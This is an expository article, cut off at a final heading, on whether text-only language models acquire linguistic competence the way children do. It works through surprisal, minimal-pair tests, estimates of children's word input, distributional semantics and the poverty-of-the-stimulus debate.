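# Can language models learn a language from text alone? Linguistic competence, grounding and the comparison with children

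## The question and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. Many have learned from text alone, meaning written or transcribed words, with no pictures, sound or anyone to talk to. Children learn a first language among people who talk to them, point at things, hand them things and answer them. Children and text-only models both come to produce grammatical sentences, but linguists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models know the language in anything like the way children do.

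The disagreement predates current language models. In 1997 the psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais argued that a general statistical learner could pick up word knowledge about as fast as children's vocabularies grow. Their example was latent semantic analysis, a method that works out how similar two words are from the documents they occur in. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* recounts this history and quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's opposing view that, in principle, today's models "can tell us nothing about language, language acquisition, human cognition, anything". The two sides disagree partly because they do not always mean the same thing by knowing a language.

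### Knowing a language and using it

Linguistic competence is a speaker's largely unconscious knowledge of a language. Linguistic performance is the use of that language, which also depends on memory, attention, aims and circumstances. Someone who says "The list of names are on my desk" and winces a moment later has made an error of performance, because the wince is evidence that they knew the rule. Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, and generative linguistics, the tradition that describes a language as a system of unconscious rules, still depends on it.

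A sentence can also be grammatical but hard to understand. Almost nobody can follow "The letter that the clerk that the mayor hired lost arrived" at first hearing. Generative linguists attribute this difficulty to limits on working memory rather than to the grammar. Memory limits can't explain what is wrong with "Those cat is asleep", which is short and easy to understand but ungrammatical. English speakers also reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", but linguists disagree about whether a rule of grammar or a limit on processing explains why. Usage-based linguists reject a sharp distinction between knowing a language and using it. They hold that a speaker's knowledge grows out of use and stays closely tied to it.

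The distinction between competence and performance is awkward to apply to models, because the text they learn from is a record of performance, including its mistakes. Millière reports the philosopher Gabe Dupre's argument that if competence and performance differ greatly, a model's success at imitating performance gives little reason to expect it to have human-like competence. The argument depends on that premise, which usage-based linguists deny.

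A fair comparison also has to allow both people and models to have their mistakes excused as lapses, or allow it for neither. It is easy to excuse a person's mistake this way while treating a model's as ignorance. Millière suggests that models may have something like lapses too, for instance when several internal mechanisms influence the output and the one that computes the grammar correctly does not always determine it. This analogy may or may not hold.

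Linguistic competence includes grammatical and lexical knowledge. Grammatical knowledge covers how words combine, including agreement, word order and how a language forms questions. Lexical knowledge covers what words mean, how their meanings relate and what they refer to. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" shows the difference, since it is grammatical but nonsensical.

These abilities also develop unevenly in models. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts from cameras that recorded children's daily lives at home. They tested grammar, word similarity and basic world knowledge separately, which revealed differences that a single overall score would have hidden. More text helped a good deal with grammar, less with word similarity, and hardly at all with telling plausible situations from implausible ones.

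### What "grounding" can mean

Distributional learning means learning about words and grammar from the contexts in which words occur. The linguist J. R. Firth summarized the idea in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." From contexts alone, a learner can work out that "otter" belongs near "beaver", "river" and "fur". Recognizing an otter at the zoo requires grounding, a connection between words and something outside language. The term "grounding" is ambiguous because it covers several such connections.

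Perceptual grounding ties a word to what something looks, sounds, smells or feels like. Active grounding ties it to what a person can do and what happens as a result. A toddler who has tried to move a chair can connect "heavy" and "push" to that experience. Social grounding comes from interacting with other people. For example, a parent looks at a cup, the child follows the parent's gaze, the parent says "cup", and the parent reacts when the child tries the word.

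Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. A speaker can refer to something without having experienced it, as people do when they talk about Napoleon without having met him. So someone can consistently hold that a text-only model's words refer to things while granting that the model has never perceived any of them.

Evidence about one kind of grounding can easily be mistaken for evidence about every kind. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, note that blind children acquire language without visual input, and conclude that typical language development does not require learning through several senses at once. But this case shows only that sight is unnecessary, because blind children still hear, touch, move about and talk with people. A text-only model does none of these things.

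### Predicting the next word

Most current models learn by next-word prediction. The procedure is simple enough to state in full, and Millière sets it out roughly as follows.

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, divides "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model takes a stretch of this text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. At the start of training, its predictions are no better than chance. The training program measures the error between the prediction and the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce that error. It repeats this through an enormous quantity of text, in which nobody has labelled the nouns or marked any sentence as ungrammatical.

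Nearly all of these models are Transformers, a network design built around self-attention, which weights each earlier word by how much it matters for the prediction. A subject several words back can therefore count for more than a noun right next to the verb, as English agreement requires.

The usual measure of how far off a prediction was is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word in its context:

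surprisal(word) = −log P(word | context)

The upright bar means "given". With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits, and a word that was certain has 0 bits. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words. Training lowers the average surprisal of the words in the training text.

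Psycholinguists use the same quantity to study people, on the theory that readers slow down at words they did not expect. Millière cites a 2022 study by Shain and colleagues, which found that the smallest version of GPT-2 matched human reading times better than GPT-3 did, although GPT-3 is much better at predicting the next word. Past some point, then, as a model gets better at predicting text, its expectations become less like those of human readers.

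### Scoring a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The verb has to agree with "keys", but a learner that simply matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would choose "is". In 2016 Linzen and colleagues tested an early neural language model on sentences of this kind, feeding in the words one at a time and comparing the probabilities of the two verb forms.

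The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is the real procedure.

| Next word after "The keys to the cabinet" | Invented probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| are | 0.20 | 2.32 bits |
| is | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |

"Are" has four times the probability of "is", or two bits less surprisal, so the model gets this pair right. When researchers say that the model "prefers" the grammatical sentence, they mean only that it gives that sentence the higher probability. The score does not depend on the size of the margin or on the remaining 75 per cent of the probability, which is spread over words such as "were" and "in". Probabilities of 0.20 for "are" and 0.19 for "is" would also have counted as correct, and 0.20 and 0.21 as an error.

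Many tests score the whole sentence instead of the verb. The words before the verb are the same in both versions and cancel out, so only the verb and what follows it can make a difference. Suppose, inventing again, that "on", "the" and "table" have probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.04 after "are", and 0.08, 0.50 and 0.04 after "is". Then the two continuations compare like this:

- with "are": 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.0004, or about 11.3 bits
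- with "is": 0.05 × 0.08 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.00008, or about 13.6 bits

The grammatical sentence is five times as probable. One pair proves very little, since guessing would give the right answer half the time, so researchers test many pairs and report the percentage correct. BLiMP, a widely used English collection, has 67 types of pair and 1,000 pairs of each type. Linguists dispute how much a high score proves, partly because speakers can judge a sentence on its own.

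### How much language a child hears

Every estimate of how many words children hear is an extrapolation from samples. In one of his two published sets of estimates, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank starts from a soft upper limit of about a million words a month and a lower figure of about 100,000 for children who hear little speech. Over sixty months, that gives 6 million to 60 million words by age five. Yang and colleagues compare this range with two others for the same age: 15 to 55 million, from Hart and Risley's work in 1992, and 10 to 35 million, from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues.

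*How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) estimates that American children hear 10 to 33 million words by age three, drawing on a later book by Hart and Risley. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts the upper bound at 30 to 40 million. Frank's average, about 1,537 words an hour, comes from hand-transcribed recordings of 42 children. At twelve waking hours a day, that is roughly 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by age three and 34 million by age five. Five-year-olds one standard deviation below the average have heard about 20 million words, and those one standard deviation above it about 58 million.

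The spread comes partly from real differences between households and partly from what researchers decide to count. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) cites hourly rates from 600 to 3,000 words, depending on social class and on whether overheard speech is included. In *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) applied several definitions of input to the same recordings from lowland Bolivia. Their estimate was four times as high when they included overlapping talk, background talk and non-linguistic vocalizations as when they counted only near and clear speech.

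Estimates of how many words a child hears also depend on the assumed number of waking hours. Dupoux's *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mostly assumes nine a day, while Frank assumes twelve, which alone raises the total by a third. A precise figure for a typical child therefore deserves some suspicion.

This uncertainty is far too small to close the gap with an ordinary training set, which Feng and colleagues put at a trillion to ten trillion words.

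| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child by age three | about 4 to 40 million |
| Child by age five | about 6 to 60 million |
| Model on child-scale data | usually 10 to 100 million |
| Model on an ordinary training set | 1 to 10 trillion |

Even the child who hears the most by age five hears only about one word for every 17,000 in the smaller of the ordinary training sets. At Frank's average rate, a person would need about 150,000 years to hear a trillion words. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives a similar estimate of 92,000 years for ChatGPT. Even with reading included, Frank's 2023 upper estimate for a literate twenty-year-old is around 400 million words, 2,500 times fewer than a trillion. Developers usually count tokens rather than words, which makes a training set look bigger and the gap somewhat wider. In Frank's 2026 experiments, 24 million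 words of speech to and by children made about 47 million tokens, but a factor of two is small compared with the overall gap.

Researchers who want a fairer comparison with children train models on child-scale data, which is text with roughly as many words as a child hears. The best-known effort is the BabyLM Challenge, a competition with training sets of 10 million and 100 million words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* likens these amounts to what a child hears up to age 13. Training on the same number of words still doesn't give a model the same experience as a child. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that a small model may go through its 100 million words ten times, for a total of a billion, while an infant hears each utterance once.

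### Three views and a compromise

Frank's 2023 paper offers three possible reasons why children need so much less language input than language models: their evolved capacities, their rich sensory experience, and the social interaction in which they hear words. Frank adds that some of the apparent gap may come from giving children easier tests. The main positions in the debate differ on which of these advantages a learner needs.

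One view is that text alone can teach a language, because the patterns in which words occur carry enough information for a general-purpose learner to recover its grammar and much of its meaning. Many generative linguists disagree. Their poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is that children know more grammar than their input could teach a learner without inborn, language-specific constraints, which a text learner lacks. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz call how children manage on so little "the central mystery of language learning". Others argue that text alone can't fully teach meaning, because words connect to nothing unless the learner has had contact with the world and with other people. A compromise view is that models have formal competence (knowledge of the rules and regularities of a language) but limited or no functional competence (the ability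 to use language to do things in the world).

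## The view that text alone can teach a language

People who hold that text alone can teach a language usually mean that a general-purpose learner could do so in principle. A stronger claim is that children also learn language this way. A model's success is direct evidence only for the first claim.

### Sorting words by their contexts

In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris looked for discovery procedures, fixed series of steps that would find the units and categories of a language in a body of text. One procedure located the boundaries between words and parts of words. A reader partway through "elephant" can guess the next letter, but almost anything may follow the final "t", so a sudden drop in predictability suggests a boundary. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) connect this procedure to the methods that now split text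 into tokens.

Harris also worked out more systematically the idea that Firth put in a phrase. This is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar contexts tend to be similar in grammar and meaning. Four sentences are enough to show the method:

- The dog slept.
- The cat slept.
- The dog chased the cat.
- The cat chased a dog.

The table counts what comes immediately before and after each of four words, including the end of a sentence.

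| Context | dog | cat | slept | chased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" before | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "a" before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "cat" before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "slept" after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "chased" after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "the" after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "a" after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sentence end after | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each column is a list of numbers, or vector. The usual way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. With counts, it runs from 0 for words that share no contexts to 1 for words that have the same contexts in the same proportions:

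cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (√(u₁² + u₂² + …) × √(v₁² + v₂² + …))

For "dog" and "cat", the numerator is 2×3 + 1×1 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 9. The denominator is √8 × √12, or about 9.8, so the cosine is 0.92.

| | dog | cat | slept | chased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0 |
| cat | 0.92 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| slept | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.41 |
| chased | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 1 |

Each noun's closest match is the other noun, and each verb's is the other verb, although the counts don't label words as nouns or verbs. "Dog" and "slept" overlap slightly because both can end a sentence. The two verbs match only moderately, because "chased" takes an object and "slept" doesn't.

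Four handpicked sentences prove nothing about English, and the method can produce serious errors. In 1979 the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that a learner who hears "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits" might put "fish" and "rabbits" in the same class and produce "must rabbits".

Landauer and Dumais tried the distributional idea on a large scale in 1997. They took about 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia, counted how often each word occurred in each of some 30,000 articles, and compressed the counts to about 300 numbers per word. After compression, two words that never share an article can still be similar if they occur with the same other words. On 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from an English exam for foreign applicants to American universities, the program chose the option with the highest cosine similarity to the question word. It scored 64 per cent, about the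 same as the average applicant. Landauer and Dumais also estimated that about three quarters of what the program learned from a passage was about words that weren't in it. They offered this as an explanation of how schoolchildren learn so many words that nobody teaches them.

Their program ignored word order, so it treated "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" as identical and could not have learned grammar. Jeffrey Elman had already tried a method that could. In 1990, he trained a small neural network to predict the next word in thousands of two- and three-word sentences, with a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word was an arbitrary code, so the code for "dog" was no more similar to the code for "cat" than to the code for "break". After training, the network's internal states nevertheless formed clusters that separated nouns from verbs and living things from objects.

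### Why predicting words rewards grammar

Suppose, for illustration, that a learner has to choose between "is" and "are", and that in one sentence out of ten the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A learner that considers only the nearest noun does best by giving a probability of 0.9 to the verb form that matches it. Its surprisal is then 0.15 bits in nine sentences out of ten and 3.32 bits in the tenth, an average of 0.47 bits. A learner that finds the subject can bring this average close to zero. Training lowers average surprisal, so it favours parameter changes that help the model find subjects.

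A model gains less from finding the subject when the nearest noun is rarely misleading. If that noun were misleading in only one sentence in a hundred, finding the subject would save just 0.08 bits per verb.

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues more generally that a learner will predict words better if it infers things the text doesn't state, such as the structure of a sentence, the intended sense of an ambiguous word and the direction of a story, because they all affect which words come next. Futrell and Mahowald describe the same thing as compression, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. The decimal expansion of 3227/555 begins 5.8144144144 and keeps repeating 144. Anyone who notices this can tell that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without doing the division. In their view, grammar is a regularity that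 allows the same kind of shortcut.

But prediction can't always explain which rule a model learns. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. "Agree with the subject" and "agree with the noun before the verb" fitted that text equally well. Given new sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the models still favoured agreement with the subject. The result is a success for this view, but since the training text fitted both rules, the preference must have come from the models' inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data.

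### Learning without built-in grammar

Piantadosi, a psychologist, draws the most sweeping conclusion from the success of language models, which is that learners do not need the principles generative linguists thought they must start with. These include limits on which noun a pronoun can refer to and on which parts of a sentence a speaker can ask about. Engineers built none of these principles into language models, which still learned to produce grammatical English.

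Part of the older case for such principles was mathematical. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for some quite simple families of languages, no learner that hears only grammatical sentences can be guaranteed to find the right grammar. If a learner settles on a grammar that allows too many sentences, it will never hear one that contradicts that grammar. Piantadosi cites a 2007 proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that a learner can overcome this problem by using probabilities.

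Suppose a narrow grammar allows ten sentences, and a generous grammar allows the same ten and ten more, with every sentence equally likely. Each shared sentence has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow grammar and 1/20 under the generous one. After the learner hears ten sentences, all from the shared set, the data are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable under the narrow grammar. The absence of the other sentences is therefore evidence against the generous grammar. Piantadosi gives the same kind of explanation for why children never say "The dog is believed is hungry": the theory that best explains the sentences they hear doesn't allow it. However, Chater and Vitányi's proof assumes an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, so it shows that the information is there but not that a child could extract it.

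Piantadosi also treats training as a way of comparing theories. A physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square could put both possibilities into one formula and let measurements determine α:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

A value of α near 1 favours distance, and a value near 0 favours its square. Training a language model is similar, except that the model has billions of parameters and it is hard to tell from their values which theory the data favoured. Chomsky objected that a child can't learn a billion parameter values in a childhood of 100 million seconds. Piantadosi answers that the parameters are not independent, so a single sentence can shift millions of them at once. In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir rejects the idea that a trained model is a serious theory of the human mind.

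Some of Piantadosi's examples are weaker than the argument. In early 2023 Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, and it moved the correct "is". But this is a single answer to a type of question that linguists have written about for decades, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback as well as text. Piantadosi's better evidence is that a version of GPT-2, which had learned only by predicting text, scored nearly 90 per cent on SyntaxGym, a collection of controlled grammar tests.

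Piantadosi concedes that language models are ordinarily trained on far more language than a child receives, but predicts that they will eventually need far less. Kodner and colleagues open their reply with this difference.

Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, make a narrower case about which verbs fit which sentence patterns. English speakers accept both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball". They also accept "The man laughed", but not "Someone laughed the man". They argue that existing theories stated in words either make no precise predictions about these patterns or need extra assumptions and hand-processed data to do so. Text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, predicted people's acceptability ratings directly.

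This is an advantage if a theory is meant to predict judgements, but it helps less with explaining why languages differ in some ways and not in others. In *Large Language Models*, a response to Ambridge and Blything, Müller (2025) argues that the models' success makes inborn grammar less plausible, but that comparing languages still requires theoretical linguistics.

### A middle position and its critics

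Futrell and Mahowald think that linguists can learn a great deal from language models, but that the models don't replace linguistics. They regard notions like "grammatical subject" as real patterns, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for descriptions that let people predict what a system will do even when its underlying mechanism is messy. In one agreement test they report, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time when the subject was plural and 79 per cent of the time when it was singular. People get 85 per cent on the same task.

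Futrell and Mahowald's main theoretical point is that a learner can leave almost every grammar open as long as it leans towards simple ones. Statisticians used to expect a learner with too many options to memorize its training data and generalize badly, which seemed to support the generative view that children must start with a restricted set of possible grammars. But very large neural networks have the capacity to memorize their training data and still generalize well, often better than more restricted networks. Futrell and Mahowald accept that children need some inductive bias, which may be inborn and even specific to language, but they deny that it has to be a strict limit on possible grammars.

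The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries on their article. The psychologist Ben Ambridge, who wishes language models had never been invented, nevertheless calls them an existence proof that a system can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories. He writes that "the question is no longer 'whether' but 'how.'" The psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that competence should be judged by use. His five-year-old speaks very competently but can't draw a sentence diagram or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical, so he sees little sense in demanding either from a model.

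The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from Icelandic. Ármannsson and colleagues tested the leading models of 2024 on a common pattern of gender agreement inside noun phrases. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 0.3 per cent of the ungrammatical ones. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. The researchers estimate that children master the pattern from no more than 20 million words, whereas the largest online collection of Icelandic text has about 2.6 billion. They searched that collection for counterexamples and found none. Newer models may well do better, but a model that learns from text ought to pick up a pattern this frequent and free of exceptions.

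In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree that research has concentrated too much on English. They would still find it very surprising if general-purpose learners could learn English but not other languages, since children learn all languages at roughly the same pace. They also think many of the objections rest on a mistake they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the inference that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. They point out that people learn language from sound and yet can represent more than sounds. They are right that the inference fails, but this means only that a model could learn grammatical structure. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model has.

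### Meaning as a role among concepts

Word meaning is harder for this view to explain than grammar, because a text-only model has never seen an otter, for example. Many supporters of the view rely on conceptual-role theories, which hold that a word's meaning is its role among other concepts, including what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who understands "widow" knows that a widow was once married and that her spouse has died, and nobody could learn that just by looking at widows. "Unicorn" also has such a role, even though there are no unicorns.

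Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this account to language models in 2022. They argued that the models probably capture important parts of meaning, because their internal states relate to one another in some of the ways that human concepts do. In their view, researchers have to examine these relations to settle the matter, because knowing that a model learned from text or that its only task was prediction is not enough.

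A word's conceptual role includes relations that context counts don't capture. The toy table records that "dog" and "cat" turn up in similar places, but not that a dog is an animal or that nothing can be both a dog and a cat. Text gives evidence about these relations, and a model has to build a representation that reflects them. Modern models at least don't give each word a single fixed vector. Futrell and Mahowald describe work in which "fire" had a slightly different vector in every sentence, with uses about campfires in one cluster and uses about burning buildings in another. This also helps with Pinker's problem, since "fish" can have one vector after "must" and another after "eat".

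Piantadosi also cites evidence that, in simple domains, a few labelled examples are enough to line up a model's word representations with the world. If this holds more widely, text can supply most of the structure of word meaning. Someone still has to provide the labels, though, and these are a small amount of grounding.

The computational linguists Capone and Lenci object that models learn the forms of language and attach meaning to them only as far as word statistics allow, whereas a human language pairs forms with meanings from the start. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that vectors do not settle the decades-old debate among philosophers and psychologists about what concepts are. Their objection also applies to conceptual-role theories, which are one position in that debate.

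### What supporters say about children

None of these authors claims that children learn a whole language from word patterns alone. Landauer and Dumais came closest, but they were explaining vocabulary rather than grammar. Ambridge thinks that children, like models, may manage without abstract rules, but he lists many things that only children have, including meanings tied to experience and things they want to say. Piantadosi's prediction about smaller training sets concerns what is possible, not how children learn. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models and children learn in different ways, and Millière recommends testing theories of acquisition with models trained in plausible learning conditions.

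Some of the sharpest critics of the strong claim are usage-based linguists, although Futrell and Mahowald think that language models support usage-based theories. Bunzeck and colleagues reply that these theories are about people using language with each other, which text-only models never do. They cite a 2019 study in which Engelmann and colleagues compared Finnish and Polish children with a computational model trained on verb endings. The children and the model acquired the endings in a similar order, with one exception. The model learned the "you" form, which was very common in the input, well before the "I" form. The children produced the "I" form earlier and more accurately, presumably because they had more to say about themselves.

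Culbertson and colleagues, who study how languages evolve, grant that if models generalize as people do, linguistic input alone is enough to get a grammar right. They add that this input comes from people with something to communicate. In laboratory experiments, volunteers learn a miniature language and pass it on to the next group. If they only have to learn and reproduce the language, it becomes easy to learn but useless for communicating, whereas if they also have to communicate with it, it develops a structure like that of real languages. Similarly, when models train on text that other models produced, the output degenerates over several rounds, and later models produce sequences that no person would write.

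## The view that grammar needs constraints a text learner lacks

Generative linguists hold that children are born with universal grammar, a set of constraints on what a human language can be, and use the speech around them to find out which of the permitted languages they are hearing. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, liken these constraints to an operating system installed in every child. If this view is right, a text-only model, which starts without such constraints, should either fail to learn some parts of grammar or need far more language than a child does to learn them.

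### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Yang and colleagues set out the main argument for universal grammar step by step, roughly as follows:

1. A child learning a rule of grammar has to choose among many generalizations that fit the sentences heard so far.
2. Children hear few or no sentences that would rule out the wrong generalizations, and nobody tells them which sentences are ungrammatical.
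3. Children nevertheless settle reliably on the right generalization.
4. A learner with no biases specific to language could not do this reliably from the same input.
5. Therefore, children have inborn biases that are specific to language.

The standard example is the English yes/no question. A child who hears both "The girl is tired" and "Is the girl tired?" could explain the pair with either of two rules about auxiliaries, which are helping verbs such as "is", "can" or "will".

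- **Linear rule:** front the first auxiliary.
- **Structural rule:** front the auxiliary of the main clause.

| Statement | Question under the linear rule | Question under the structural rule |
|---|---|---|
| The girl is tired. | Is the girl tired? | Is the girl tired? |
| The girl is feeding a dog that can swim. | Is the girl feeding a dog that can swim? | Is the girl feeding a dog that can swim? |
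| The girl who can swim is tired. | Can the girl who swim is tired? | Is the girl who can swim tired? |

The rules give different results only when a clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main auxiliary. To get the last question right, a learner has to treat "the girl who can swim" as a unit and skip the "can" inside it.

Questions like that are rare. Yang and colleagues cite a 2002 estimate by Julie Legate and Charles Yang that such questions make up less than 0.1 per cent of the sentences in child-directed speech. Yang and colleagues' own count was 0.22 per cent. Yet in a 1987 experiment by Crain and Nakayama, children from about the age of four and a half consistently used the structural rule.

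Premise 2 is weaker here than it looks. By Frank's estimate, the average child hears 34 million words by age five. If sentences average five words, that is 6.8 million sentences, and 0.1 per cent of them is 6,800. A learner that used these sentences well might need only a fraction of them.

Other rules are better evidence for this view. English speakers can shorten "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", where "who" is the person who would laugh. Yang and colleagues estimate that children get no direct evidence of this restriction, yet shortly before they turn four, children judge such sentences much as adults do.

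A text learner that mastered these rules from roughly what a child hears would count against premise 4. A model trained on a trillion words does not refute the premise, because the premise is about learners that get the same input as a child.

The modelling results on yes/no questions are mixed. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, learned a linear rule. Futrell and Mahowald report that Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data in 2025 but trained models to predict words, and that these models learned the structural rule. So what a network learns from a set of sentences can depend on its training task. Yang and colleagues caution that most successes of this kind used artificial text. Their own models, trained on as few as 10 million words of more realistic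 text, did better than chance on such rules but learned less efficiently than children.

### How much constraint a learner needs

Kodner and colleagues argue that even a model that learned from a child's input would not refute the generative view. They rely on computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can learn from given data. One of its main results is that the wider the range of languages a learner must be able to learn, the more data or computing it needs. No practical learner can learn every language that a computer program could describe. Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner is not a counterexample because it is not practical.

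Kodner and colleagues also deny that neural networks are blank slates. In a 2020 experiment, Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several designs on a small dataset that fitted both a linear and a hierarchical rule. Transformers learned the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, learned the linear one, although nobody had programmed them to favour either. Kodner and colleagues conclude that if a model ever learns from a child-sized amount of text, it will be because its design contains useful constraints. They ask what those constraints would be if not some form of universal grammar.

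They are right that a learner needs constraints, but the mathematics doesn't establish premise 5, that these constraints are specific to language. If any helpful bias counts as universal grammar, the generative view becomes almost impossible to deny and much less interesting. Futrell and Mahowald reply that many of the soft biases of large networks, which favour some grammars without excluding others, would help with tasks other than language.

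Soft constraints make a language that violates them slower to learn, while hard constraints make it unlearnable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner starts out treating the structural rule as 100 times as probable as the linear one, but grows up hearing a language that uses the linear rule. Suppose also that each question that distinguishes the rules is twice as probable under the linear rule. After ten such questions, the evidence favours the linear rule by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, so the learner now treats it as about ten times as probable as the structural rule. A learner with a hard constraint gives the linear rule a probability of zero from the start, and no evidence can raise it.

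### Prediction and explanation

Another objection, from Chomsky and colleagues, is that machine learning can describe and predict but not explain. This would apply even to a model that learned from very little text. In their example, predicting that an apple will fall is different from explaining why it falls, because an explanation also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. Linguists must likewise explain why human languages have some patterns and not others.

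Katzir gives an example involving words like "every" and "most". To find out whether most boys smoke, you only need to check the boys. A hypothetical word "gleeb" works differently, because "Gleeb boys smoke" is true if there are more boys than smokers. Checking that would also require counting the smokers who aren't boys. The idea is easy to express, as in "Boys outnumber smokers", but no known language has a word like "gleeb". Katzir attributes such gaps to inborn biases and sees nothing in a language model that would lead us to expect the gaps.

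Futrell and Mahowald reply that models do have biases that match real properties of languages. Their main example is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Models trained to predict the next word learn languages with this property more easily, and people may too, because they also process a sentence as it arrives. This could explain much about word order, but it doesn't explain the case of "gleeb", because "gleeb" would appear in the same position as "most".

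Kodner and colleagues go further and deny that a language model is a scientific theory at all. They compare it to Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy, which used circles upon circles to predict the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's first sun-centred system did, although Copernicus was closer to the truth. In linguistic theory, they argue, agreement depends on the structure of a sentence, so the theory predicts that no language has verbs that always agree with the third word. A model that gets English agreement right makes no prediction about other languages.

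They also reject Piantadosi's comparison with a physicist who uses data to choose between two laws of gravity. The physicist already has both laws from a theory, and the fitting procedure only selects one, so it is a tool for testing theories. Even if a trained model contains a theory, as Piantadosi thinks, linguists can't use it to explain anything until somebody extracts it from the parameters. Chesi (2025) adds that the models' success doesn't refute generative linguistics and supports several of its central intuitions.

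Part of the complaint is that OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design or training data, so outsiders could not reproduce or properly examine it. That is a good reason not to base a science on commercial chatbots, but it doesn't apply to the small models that researchers train themselves.

Futrell and Mahowald concede the main point and want to use language models as model systems, much as biologists use animals. Dolphins find prey by echolocation and sharks by sensing electric fields. A dolphin studying sharks could not assume that they hunt the way it does, but it could still learn which parts of its own method are necessary for catching prey. This claim is more modest than Piantadosi's and more defensible.

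### The claim about impossible languages

A model system is less useful if it can learn anything at all. Chomsky and colleagues raise this objection to language models, writing that they "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language breaks the constraints that generative linguists attribute to all human languages, for instance if the position of a word ending depends on a count of words. Their essay supports this claim by citing a 2020 study by Mitchell and Bowers, which found that recurrent networks learned subject–verb agreement well even in unnatural versions of a language, such as one with partly reversed sentences.

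Linguists have no direct evidence of which languages children are unable to learn. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) points out that bringing up a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical. Linguists infer the limits mostly from features that existing languages lack, but a feature can be absent by historical accident.

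In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) cite brain-imaging studies of adults in which a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to impossible rules than to possible ones. But Futrell and Mahowald note that in one of these studies, by Musso and colleagues in 2003, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Adults can evidently learn both kinds of rule, though the brain may handle them differently.

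### How Kallini and colleagues tested it

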